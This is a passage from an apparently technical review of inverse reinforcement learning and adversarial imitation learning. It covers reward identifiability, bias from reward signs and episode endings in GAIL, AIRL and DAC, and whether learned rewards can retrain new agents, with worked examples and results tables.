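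A state-only reward has only 16 unknowns here, fewer than the number of data points, so most policies can't be explained by a state-only reward, although an unrestricted reward can explain any policy. Cao and colleagues give a system of linear equations for checking whether a state-only reward exists for a given policy. If the system has no exact solution, they suggest choosing v by least squares, which allows the reward to depend on the action but keeps that dependence as small as possible.

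They also show that, in a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is unique if and only if the states are linked. Without the links, one can always add some number c to the reward in one group of states and subtract c/γ in the group that follows, as in the corridor example with 0.9 and 1.

The alternative to restricting the reward is to collect better data. Suppose two experts have the same reward but different discount factors, or work under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues show that each state and action then gives one linear equation for the two unknown value functions. The 16-state problem has 64 equations for 32 unknowns. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine even an action-dependent reward up to a constant. This works because an expert's choices depend on both immediate and expected future reward, and a less patient expert gives future reward less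 weight.

In the corridor, an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would expose the altered reward. The additions to the reward over a two-step detour through an even and an odd cell would no longer cancel. They would total 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, before discounting for when the detour happens, so the expert would dawdle more than it does under the true reward. But observing experts with two different discount factors is not always enough to expose an altered reward. If the corridor never ended, the agent would stand in an even cell on every other step no matter what it did, so a bonus for even cells would arrive on a fixed schedule and would not change any expert's behaviour, whatever its discount factor. Only different dynamics, such as an added action that lets the agent stay in its cell, would reveal the bonus.

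A deadline can also help identify the reward, because an expert with three steps left behaves differently from the same expert with thirty. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, consider deterministic tasks with a fixed horizon. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d steps, then observing its policy at each time over a horizon of at least d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant. This assumes that the reward doesn't change over time and that any final reward at the deadline is known. The corridor again fails to meet the conditions, because the agent can't stay in place.

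Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward also depend on the next state, which introduces another ambiguity. If an action leads to one of two states at random, the reward for one outcome can be raised and the other lowered without changing the average. They call this S′-redistribution and prove that the policy of a maximum-entropy expert determines the reward precisely up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The policy of a strictly optimal expert determines much less about the reward, since it shows which actions are best but not by how much.

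S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an impossible step, because such a step doesn't affect the average. This leads to a bleak result about transfer. For any choice of target average rewards for each state and action, some reward fits the expert perfectly in the training environment and also matches those targets in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ. The network with no data on "press right and land in cell 1" is an example. The result requires rewards that can depend freely on the next state, so it doesn't apply to a state-only g or to AIRL's split form with such a g.

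Skalse and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity does not matter for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy expert share the same optimal policies there. It matters when the goal is to recover a reward for use elsewhere. For that goal they recommend combining sources with different ambiguities, such as demonstrations from several environments. Another source is a person's repeated comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. If the person errs more often the closer the returns are, according to an exact formula, then unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step. With real people the formula would hold only roughly.

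### When actions have random outcomes

AIRL's recovery theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, but Fu and colleagues' statement that a state-only reward transfers does not. In their proof of that statement, the potential of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes, must be the same for every action. They conclude that the potential itself must be the same for every outcome, which doesn't follow.

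Suppose one button always leads to state X, while another leads to Y or Z with equal probability. An expert's choice between the buttons shows how it values X relative to the average of Y and Z. Raising Z's value by 1 and lowering Y's by 1 would not change that choice, even though Fu and colleagues' definition links all three states. A learned reward that gets the values of Y and Z wrong in this way could lead to a bad choice in a new environment where a button leads straight to Z.

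Cao and colleagues criticise the definition for leaving the role of actions unclear. In their extreme example, only one action is available, so the expert never makes a choice and reveals nothing, even though chance may link every state to every other. They repair the theorem by requiring that each state have as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The example above fails this requirement because it has two buttons but three outcomes. The requirement is easy to check but stricter than necessary, and they also give an exact test that uses all the states together. A problem with 16 states and 4 actions gives 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, so it can pass the exact test even if every action can lead to any state. That would explain how a state-only reward could be recoverable in Fu and colleagues' random problems if the transitions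 there were random too.

Identifiability concerns what the data allow. AIRL's discriminator has a separate problem with random outcomes. Imagine a slippery corridor where each button moves the agent the wrong way one time in five, and an expert that presses right in cell 2 with probability 0.9. The floor is equally slippery for expert and learner, so the probability of slipping cancels when the discriminator compares them. The ideal f is therefore log 0.9 = −0.105 for pressing right and log 0.1 = −2.303 for pressing left, wherever the agent lands. But when it lands in cell 3, AIRL's f is

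g(2) + 0.9h(3) − h(2),

which is one number, whichever button the agent pressed. No choice of g and h makes it equal to both −0.105 and −2.303. The discriminator cannot reach its ideal, and the derivation of g = r + constant never gets started.

Letting g depend on the action restores a perfect fit, but this doesn't help, because g becomes the advantage again. The ideal f doesn't depend on where the agent slips, so h has to be equal in all the cells that a given action can lead to. All the shaping then moves into g.

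Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The estimate is correct on average if h is the value function. However, the discriminator exponentiates f and divides before anything is averaged, so the errors from lucky and unlucky transitions don't cancel. Each error comes from the difference between the value of the state reached and the average value of the states that were possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same difference when comparing two ways of fitting a reward to demonstrations. One maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, and the other, which is the formulation behind GAIL, chooses the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. The two agree with unlimited data, and also with a finite number of demonstrations if the dynamics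 are deterministic. If transitions are random, a finite number of demonstrations leaves a remainder made up of these differences. With this remainder, the likelihood problem may have false optima, while the other problem stays convex.

The formula itself suggests a repair for AIRL, which is to replace h(s′) with its average over the possible next states:

f(s, a) = g(s) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

In the slippery corridor, "right" and "left" then get different averages, and f can equal the advantage exactly. Cao and colleagues' test again determines whether g is unique. This approach requires the transition probabilities or a learned model of them, while AIRL was attractive partly because it works without either.

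### Recovering a reward from limited data

All these identifiability results assume that the expert's policy is known exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the results can be badly misleading when it is not.

Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, or 0.25 + β if the agent takes action 0 in state 0. With one expert in each environment, the standard condition for recovering the reward holds for every β above zero, however small.

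Suppose an algorithm returns the exact opposite of the true reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert picks them at random, which is also optimal under the reversed reward. In the second, actions have so little effect that the expert is almost optimal under the reversed reward, with a shortfall proportional to β. An algorithm working from a finite set of recordings might not detect the error. But in a third environment, where the agent's choices matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the optimum, on a scale where a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10.

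The condition only tests whether the two environments share any shaping besides adding a constant, not how close they come to sharing one. For a small β they share none, but some shapings are very nearly common to both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this closeness with the principal angles between the two sets of shapings, which generalise the angle between two lines. If the angles are large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer to any dynamics with a bounded loss. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to dynamics close to the original ones. When collecting demonstrations, a second environment therefore helps more the more differently actions work there, and recording the same arm in a second kitchen with the same physics may add very little.

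Their 2026 work concerns how many demonstrations are needed. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, and those for the weights also required every policy to visit every state sufficiently often. The new bound doesn't require this, and a suitable form of it still holds if no reward in the chosen class explains the expert exactly. In deterministic environments where some reward in the class does explain the expert exactly, no method can improve on the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors.

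The same work shows that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of all the policies under consideration, this kind of IRL is equivalent to fitting a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. AIRL's unrestricted f is such a reward. Learning more than a copy of the policy requires restrictions on the reward or data from more than one environment.

The fast rate does not guarantee transfer either. It measures the error in the weights by how strongly each change of the reward affects the fit to the expert, so an adjustment that changes no behaviour, like the one that separated even cells from odd ones, counts as no error.

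## Bias from the reward's sign and from episode endings

The unknown constant in AIRL's recovered reward matters once episodes can end. Most implementations stop counting rewards at the end of an episode, which is equivalent to giving a reward of 0 on every later step. An agent's choice to end an episode therefore depends on how its learned rewards compare with this 0, which isn't learned from the expert.

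Three ways of converting D into a reward are common. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive, the alternative log D is always negative, and AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign.

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every step in the corridor. Any preference between policies then comes from the conversion alone. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Conversion | Reward per step | Walk from cell 0 to the goal | Shuttle forever |
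|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 2.38 | 6.93 |
| log D | −0.693 | −2.38 | −6.93 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive conversion favours shuttling, and the negative one favours the quickest way out.

Kostrikov and colleagues ran this test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With D fixed at 0.5 and the positive conversion, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. Even without demonstrations, it beat an agent trained by supervised learning to copy the expert's actions. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) found the opposite bias in an empty grid room where only reaching the goal ends the episode. Agents trained on a constant negative reward, log 0.5, reached the goal in every test episode. A good score on either task is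 therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

### Looping beats the expert

Training the discriminator doesn't solve the problem. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with an example that has three states: 1, 2 and a goal that ends the episode. From state 1 the agent can only go to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to 1 or on to the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal.

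Their numbers come out if the learner turns back once, going 1, 2, 1, 2, goal. The step from 1 to 2 then makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, which gives 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The expert never turns back, so D is 0 there. The positive conversion gives

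- r₁ = −log(1 − 0.5) = 0.693 for going from 1 to 2,
- r_g = −log(1 − 2/3) = 1.099 for going to the goal,
- 0 for turning back.

The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms. This divides every reward by the same number and doesn't affect the comparison.

The expert's path returns r₁ + γr_g, and the path with one loop returns r₁ + γ × 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r_g. The expert's path is better only if

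r₁ < r_g(1 − γ²)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the right side is 0.0201 × 1.099 = 0.022. The actual r₁ is about thirty times larger. The expert's path returns 1.78, looping once returns 2.44, and looping forever returns 34.8.

These rewards would change as the discriminator keeps training. If the learner stopped going to the goal, D for the step to the goal would approach 1 and the reward for that step would grow without limit, which would draw the learner back. But the rewards would not keep the learner at the expert's policy. At a perfect match, each of the expert's two steps has a reward of 0.693, for a return of 1.38, while endless looping still gives a return of 34.8.

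This doesn't contradict Ho and Ermon's theory, which assumes that tasks never end. In such tasks, every policy's occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), so an agent can visit one state-action pair more often only by visiting others less. When episodes can end, a looping agent takes more steps than the expert and collects reward for them.

### A learned reward for the time after the end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an algorithm by Kostrikov and colleagues, restores the missing steps. It treats the agent as staying in an absorbing state after the episode ends, and it learns a reward for that state. DAC adds one number to each state vector, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all the other numbers to 0 in the absorbing state. It also adds one step from the absorbing state to itself to every finished expert and learner episode. The discriminator scores this step like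 any other.

If r_a is the learned reward in the absorbing state, the return from finishing now is the last step's reward plus γr_a/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues tried computing this sum directly, but found it much less stable than having the agent learn it through its value estimates during training.

In the three-state example, the expert's episode now has three recorded steps and the looping learner's has five. An ideal discriminator outputs 0.455 for the step from state 1 to state 2, and 0.625 for both the step to the goal and the absorbing state. The corresponding rewards are 0.606 for the first and 0.981 for each of the other two.

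| Path | Return if the end pays 0 | Return with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's path | 1.78 | 97.7 |
| One loop, then the goal | 2.44 | 96.4 |
| Endless loop | 34.8 | 30.5 |

The expert's path is now the best of the three.

AIRL's conversion also needs this correction, even though its reward can take either sign. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent can improve its return by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly do this instead of imitating the expert. With DAC, a hopper that falls over keeps receiving the absorbing state's reward, which is strongly negative if the expert rarely falls.

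DAC was tested on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. An agent trained with the positive conversion and no absorbing state failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. The two may have differed in the conversion as well as the absorbing state, because the published listing of DAC uses AIRL's conversion.

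DAC also reduced interaction with the environment by a factor of 10 on average. GAIL needed as many as 25 million steps on some simulated control tasks. DAC saves steps by storing the learner's old data and reusing it to train both the policy and the discriminator. As a result, D compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies and no longer estimates p/q for the current one. Reweighting the old data would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without them.

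### Several ways for an episode to end

DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending. Jena and colleagues argue that this fails when some endings are successes and others are failures. They tested this claim in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava also ends it. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, but the agent succeeds only if it has opened the red door first. The table gives success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

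| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

DAC's 0.26 in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. In the three-state example, the absorbing state contributes 96.1 of the expert's return of 97.7, and the step that ends the episode contributes only 0.97. If a wrong door led to the same absorbing state, the agent would lose about 1% of its return by opening it, which may explain DAC's score. The discriminator could tell different endings apart if each kind had its own absorbing state, but someone would have to define the kinds first.

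Jena and colleagues recommend using AIRL's conversion without any absorbing state, and call it a neutral reward. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent one step from the goal receives R by taking that step. If it instead alternates forever between wrong and right actions, it receives −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than R. If the rewards are R and 0, as under a positive conversion, alternating gives γR/(1 − γ²). This exceeds R when γ is above about 0.618, and practitioners almost always use a higher γ.

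The neutral reward did best in all three worlds with several endings. Its lead over DAC in GoToDoor is too large to dismiss, but its lead over log D is much smaller, and three training runs are too few to establish it. The DAC results come from Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, which, unlike the original, doesn't reuse old data.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) avoids survival bias, its name for the pull towards long episodes, by rewarding the agent only once per episode. In a grid world with written instructions, the discriminator scores the whole episode, and the agent receives −log(1 − D) when it ends the episode with a special "Done" action. Delay only discounts this reward, so the agent gains nothing by looping. However, this makes the reward sparse again.

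When the agent could not end its own episodes, the success rate of Żołna and colleagues' full method fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on the easiest of three tasks and from 99.6% to 15.9% on the hardest. In a separate test with plain GAIL, training the discriminator on unfinished episodes as well as finished ones lowered success on the same two tasks from 98.7% to 93.6% and from 94.9% to 85.0%. They suspect this happens because the opening of an expert's episode looks too much like a failed attempt.

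### When falling over is the easy way out

Jena and colleagues' argument for neutral rewards assumes that the agent can already choose the expert's action. An untrained agent that picks at random among four actions chooses the expert's action a quarter of the time, so it averages −R/2 per step and gains by ending the episode in any way it can.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight conversions on six simulated control tasks. The table gives results for four of them, using five demonstrations per task and training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from newly collected data. Wang normalised the returns so that values near 1 indicate successful imitation.

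| Conversion | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.101 | 0.966 | 1.101 | 1.007 | 0.913 | 1.069 |
| log D | 0.014 | 0.020 | 1.104 | −0.004 | 0.887 | −0.001 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.014 | 0.324 | 1.105 | −0.004 | 0.912 | −0.001 |
| exp(D) | −0.008 | 0.698 | 1.107 | 0.562 | 0.913 | 0.243 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes always run to the time limit, and the way the discriminator's output is converted into a reward hardly matters. In the other four tasks, an episode can end early, typically because the robot falls, and both log D and the neutral reward do badly. The neutral reward plausibly succeeded in the grid worlds because an agent there has to walk to a door or to the lava to end the episode, whereas an untrained one-legged robot falls over by accident.

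Results also depend on the learning algorithm. The neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker with TD3, which reuses old data. The negative conversion failed on that task with every algorithm Wang tried.

Wang concludes that the positive conversion's bias may be less widespread than people had thought. The experiments can't support this. None of the six tasks rewards an agent for ending the episode as soon as possible, so the bias was present but pushed the agent toward the right behavior.

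A positive sign is not sufficient either, as exp(D) shows. Its reward ranges from 1 for the worst behaviour to 2.718 for the best, and Wang suspects that rewarding bad steps this much spoils early training. Three other positive conversions, D, D² and √D, start from 0 and did about as well as −log(1 − D).

### Forward KL on the Fetch robot

FAIRL, a method from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, minimises the forward KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the expert's steps. Its reward is −(p/q) log(p/q), which can be positive or negative.

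*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) presents AIM, a method for learning a reward that leads to a given goal, and compares it with FAIRL. In the four tasks used, a simulated Fetch robot arm moves its gripper or an object to a goal. FAIRL failed to learn any of them. When the researchers adjusted its reward to be always negative, it performed about as well as AIM, whose reward is never positive.

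Durugkar and colleagues suggest that the arm hovers near the goal because it keeps collecting FAIRL's positive reward there, whereas reaching the goal would end the episode. They did not test this explanation separately.

The reward formula may be another reason. The reward is close to 0 when p/q is close to 0, peaks at 0.368 when p/q is 0.368, and turns negative once p/q exceeds 1. A step five times as frequent in the target data as in the learner's (p/q = 5) has a reward of −5 log 5 = −8.05. A learner that rarely reaches the goal can therefore get more reward by stopping just short of it than by arriving, even before counting the rewards it loses when the episode ends. Subtracting any constant above 0.368 makes the reward negative everywhere, so the arm does better by finishing sooner. This works because the arm has no quicker way to end the episode than to succeed. On Hopper, where falling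 over ends the episode, the same change would reward falling.

### Searching for a better conversion

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* splits the reward calculation into two parts. The discriminator estimates the density ratio p/q, and a reward-assignment function converts its logarithm, x = log(p/q), into a reward. GAIL's function is log(1 + eˣ), AIRL's is x, and FAIRL's is −x eˣ. The negative conversion log D is −log(1 + e⁻ˣ). Most earlier work on stabilizing adversarial imitation tried to improve the ratio estimate. The 2025 paper left the discriminator unchanged and searched for a better reward-assignment function.

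The search started from these four functions. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of functions with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The researchers trained an agent on each candidate and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The best candidates went into the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, the winner was

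r(x) = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1].

Since sigmoid(x) is D, this equals D³/[D² + (1 − D)²]. The resulting algorithm is called DAIL. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting points.

DAIL also beat all four on two other simplified Atari games. On five simulated robots, it had a higher mean score than the others but a slightly lower median than AIRL's conversion. Its advantage over GAIL depends on the regularisation used to stop the discriminator from overfitting. Across the three games, DAIL beat GAIL with three of five regularisation settings. It scored 0.85 to GAIL's 0.73 with the setting used in the search, but 0.80 to GAIL's 0.85 with no regularisation.

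The researchers attribute the gain to the function's values at low x. Steps typical of random behaviour have x around −2. GAIL gives such a step a reward of 0.127, which is 18% of the 0.693 it gives when learner and expert match. DAIL gives it 0.002, less than 1% of its 0.25 at a match. This agrees with the failure of exp(D) in Wang's experiments, where bad steps received a large share of the reward that good steps did.

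DAIL does not remove termination bias. Its reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it favours long episodes whenever ending one brings no reward. That suits these games, in which a player loses by letting the episode end. In the same experiments, AIRL's conversion did slightly better than GAIL's on the robots, whose episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, so no agent could end one early. AIRL's conversion did poorly in the games, where episodes could end early, and the researchers blame its mostly negative rewards. DAIL's discovered function also has no convergence guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to any valid divergence of the kind behind GAIL and AIRL.

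### What a learned ending reveals about the expert

Removing termination bias recovers at most the expert's preference about episode endings. DAC's absorbing state removes the agent's reason to loop or to quit, but it doesn't make the expert's aim any clearer. When the agent matches the expert perfectly, a GAIL-type discriminator outputs an uninformative 0.5 in the absorbing state, as it does on every other step.

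AIRL's split into g and h can use the absorbing state to recover the reward without an unknown constant. The recovery theorem gives g = r + (1 − γ)c, with c unknown. If the theorem's conditions hold and the absorbing state is linked to the other states, the same equation applies in the absorbing state. This link requires some state from which the expert could either end the episode or continue. Since r is 0 in the absorbing state, g there equals (1 − γ)c, and subtracting this value from g everywhere leaves r.

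The constant can be determined only if the data include a choice between stopping and continuing. In the version of the corridor where the agent collects its reward during a last step in cell 4, that cell leads only to the end, and no other cell leads to the end. The expert never decides whether to stop, so the constant remains unknown. The ambiguity between even and odd cells also remains, because an absorbing state after cell 4 doesn't link the two groups.

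## Training a new agent on the finished reward

A recovered reward is useful only if it still works after its own training ends. To test this, the reward is frozen and a new policy with random weights is trained on it with ordinary reinforcement learning, either in the task the expert demonstrated or in a similar one. The reward passes if the new agent learns to do what the expert did. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test in their maze and ant transfer experiments, but much of the work on adversarial imitation reports only the score of the policy that trained alongside the discriminator.

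### How a good policy can leave a bad reward behind

In the single state from earlier, the expert goes right with probability 0.9. If the learner overshoots to 0.95, GAIL gives left the higher reward. This pulls the learner back, and the next discriminator update changes the rewards again. The training loop produces a good policy because the reward keeps changing in this way. But if someone freezes the reward while left has the higher reward, a new agent trained on it will go left every time.

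AIRL's f doesn't have this problem in theory, since a perfectly fitted f is the same whatever the learner does. In practice f is a neural network, reliable only where it has had recent data. Late in training the learner behaves much like the expert, so the data from both cover the same small set of states. A new agent starts by acting at random and spends its early training in states that the discriminator was last trained on long ago, if at all.

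*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of training a new agent on the finished reward to a computational shortcut. Older IRL algorithms trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, which tested each reward. GAIL and AIRL save computation by skipping this step, but they no longer guarantee that the final reward can train an agent from scratch.

A new agent may fail because the policy that maximizes the reward differs from the expert's, in which case more training doesn't help. Or that policy may be fine but hard to find, because the reward is nearly constant across the states an untrained agent visits. A longer training run can distinguish the two cases, though few experiments include one.

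### Learning how to behave when the task is already known

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They note that it is fairly easy to write a reward for whether a household robot has taken out the rubbish, but much harder to write one for how it should behave while doing so. They therefore treat the task reward as known and learn only the rest, which they call the common-sense reward. Their discriminator is AIRL's with the task reward added to f, so f has to account only for what the task reward does not.

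They chose the experts' preferences themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. The experts controlled a simulated robot arm in Meta-world, a collection of manipulation tasks. Some experts received an extra reward for moving the hand at a speed close to 0.8, and others for keeping the total size of each action close to 3. Neither preference depends on the task, so both should be easy to carry over.

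The first experiment used 60,000 trajectories from one expert doing one task with one target position. During IRL, the learner learned to match the expert's speed. A new agent then trained on the same task and target, using the task reward plus the final version of f. It completed the task every time but did not match the expert's speed. The correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was 0.18.

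The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect f includes shaping and would not track the true reward step by step. The retraining failure is more serious, since shaping alone shouldn't change the best policy in the same environment. The comparison is harder to interpret because Glazer and colleagues scaled f during IRL by how well the agent was doing on the task reward, but gave the new agent f at full weight. However, their later experiments had the same mismatch, and those rewards did carry over.

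In their second experiment, Glazer and colleagues used five experts, each with a different target for the same task, and 10,000 trajectories from each, which was less data in total but more varied. New agents with new targets now reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on the task the reward was learned from, depending on which task that was. In other tasks they reached only 20% to 50%. An agent trained on the task reward alone reached about 40% in the one task for which the paper gives that figure, so the learned reward probably contributed little outside its original task.

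The last experiment used demonstrations from six tasks with five targets each, and tested on a task that was not among them.

| Training in the unseen task | Hand speed | Success | Action size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (true common-sense reward) | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward plus learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
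| Multi-task AIRL | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The columns for speed and action size come from separate experiments. The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Multi-task AIRL, which had to learn the whole reward instead of being given the task's part of it, did badly even though it also had demonstrations from the test task.

Task variety plausibly helps because the tasks share one f but have different value functions. With a single task, f can absorb that task's value function and any accidental habits of its expert. A shared f is much less able to absorb either. Cao and colleagues' identifiability results rest on a similar idea, that one reward has to explain experts in several situations.

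### Choosing a reward by the policy it produces

AIRL adjusts its reward to separate the expert's data from the learner's. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the expert better. Each round of BC-IRL has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward, which depends only on the state.
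2. Improve the policy on these scores with one PPO update.
3. Compare the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the states of the demonstrations, and compute the squared difference.
4. Differentiate this error back through the PPO update to find which change to the reward would have made it smaller, and make that change.

Step 3 uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, which copies an expert's actions by supervised learning. Here the loss changes the policy only indirectly, through the reward. The reward is also trained in every state the learner explores, because any score given in step 1 can affect the update in step 2.

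The difference shows in a small navigation task, where four demonstrations of five steps each move a point to a goal in the middle of a plane. AIRL's reward is high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low everywhere else. BC-IRL's reward rises towards the goal from every direction, so it can guide an agent from anywhere on the plane. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode for four methods, with three training runs each.

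| Policy | BC-IRL | AIRL | Guided cost learning | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the reward | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| New, same starting points | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 0.08 |
| New, different starting points | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.04 |

Guided cost learning produced the best policy but the worst reward. AIRL and f-IRL passed the test from the original starting points and had trouble only from new starting points. AIRL's figure of 0.53 is very uncertain because its standard error is 0.78.

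Szot and colleagues also trained agents for longer to test whether AIRL's reward was wrong or only slow to learn from. With 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the agent trained on AIRL's reward got to within 0.08 of the goal from the new starting points as well. The reward had its maximum in nearly the right place, but gave no guidance to an agent that started outside the X.

The same comparison on a simulated Fetch arm used 100 demonstrations. The arm had to move its hand to a goal within 20 steps, and the demonstrated goals lay in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. New agents with goals from the same cube succeeded 100% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 96% with AIRL's. In the hardest test, the goals came from a cube with sides of 0.55 metres, and the original cube made up only about 5% of its volume.

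| What was carried over to the largest cube | Success |
|---|---|
| BC-IRL's reward, new policy | 76% |
| AIRL's reward, new policy | 34% |
| BC-IRL's old policy | 48% |
| AIRL's old policy | 38% |
| GAIL's old policy | 37% |
| Behavioural cloning's old policy | 35% |

Someone with AIRL's reward would have done no worse by keeping the old policy and skipping the retraining.

The 96% in the original cube is hard to reconcile with the failure that Glazer and colleagues found in an unchanged task. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Szot and colleagues used AIRL's split and transferred only g, a function of the state, and their tasks required reaching certain states. Glazer and colleagues used one undivided f that could depend on the action and the next state. The episodes in BC-IRL's tests were also very short, which makes it easier for an untrained agent to reach the rewarded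 region by chance.

BC-IRL requires the expert's actions, so it can't learn from videos alone. It also requires a learning algorithm whose updates are differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out SAC, a widely used algorithm that reuses old data. The tests of BC-IRL all involve moving something to a point, for which a bowl-shaped reward is ideal, so they don't show what it would learn in a task with several distinct steps.

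### Giving the discriminator beginners to look at

Sapora and colleagues kept the adversarial loop but changed its input data. They trained a GAIL-type discriminator on the states in 100 expert trajectories for several simulated robots, then trained new agents on the final reward. On Ant, the new agent ended with a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new agents stopped improving well short of the expert's performance.

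Their repaired version, IRL++, has three main additions:

- The discriminator trains on all the learner's past trajectories, so that it doesn't forget what bad behaviour looks like.
- Five learners train in parallel with five discriminators, and the reward is the average of the five outputs. A state that one discriminator has never seen may be familiar to another.
- Now and then the algorithm resets a learner to random weights, often at first and less often later.

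They then measured the correlation between the learned and the true reward, both for each addition by itself and with some of them removed.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With stored trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

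Resetting the policy matters most, because each reset makes the discriminator train on data from an untrained policy, the same kind of data that a new agent will later produce. The larger network made things worse, so a lack of capacity did not cause the problem. DAC also trained its discriminator on old trajectories, but only to reduce interaction with the environment, whereas for retraining the comparison with past policies is itself the purpose.

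New agents trained on IRL++'s reward did much better, but they still learned slowly on Walker and Ant. EvIL, the complete method, therefore adds potential-based shaping. Sapora and colleagues tried using the value estimates from the expert's training as the potential, which helped on Ant but hurt on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suspect that these estimates are accurate only in the states a good policy visits, whereas a new agent needs help in the others.

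EvIL searches for a potential that makes learning fast, instead of using the value function. It adds random noise to the potential's parameters to create 64 variants, trains a new agent on the learned reward with each variant, and records the area under each learning curve. It then shifts the parameters towards the variants with larger areas, and repeats the process for 300 generations. Adding more reward can't increase a variant's area, because its shaping rewards add up to zero over an episode.

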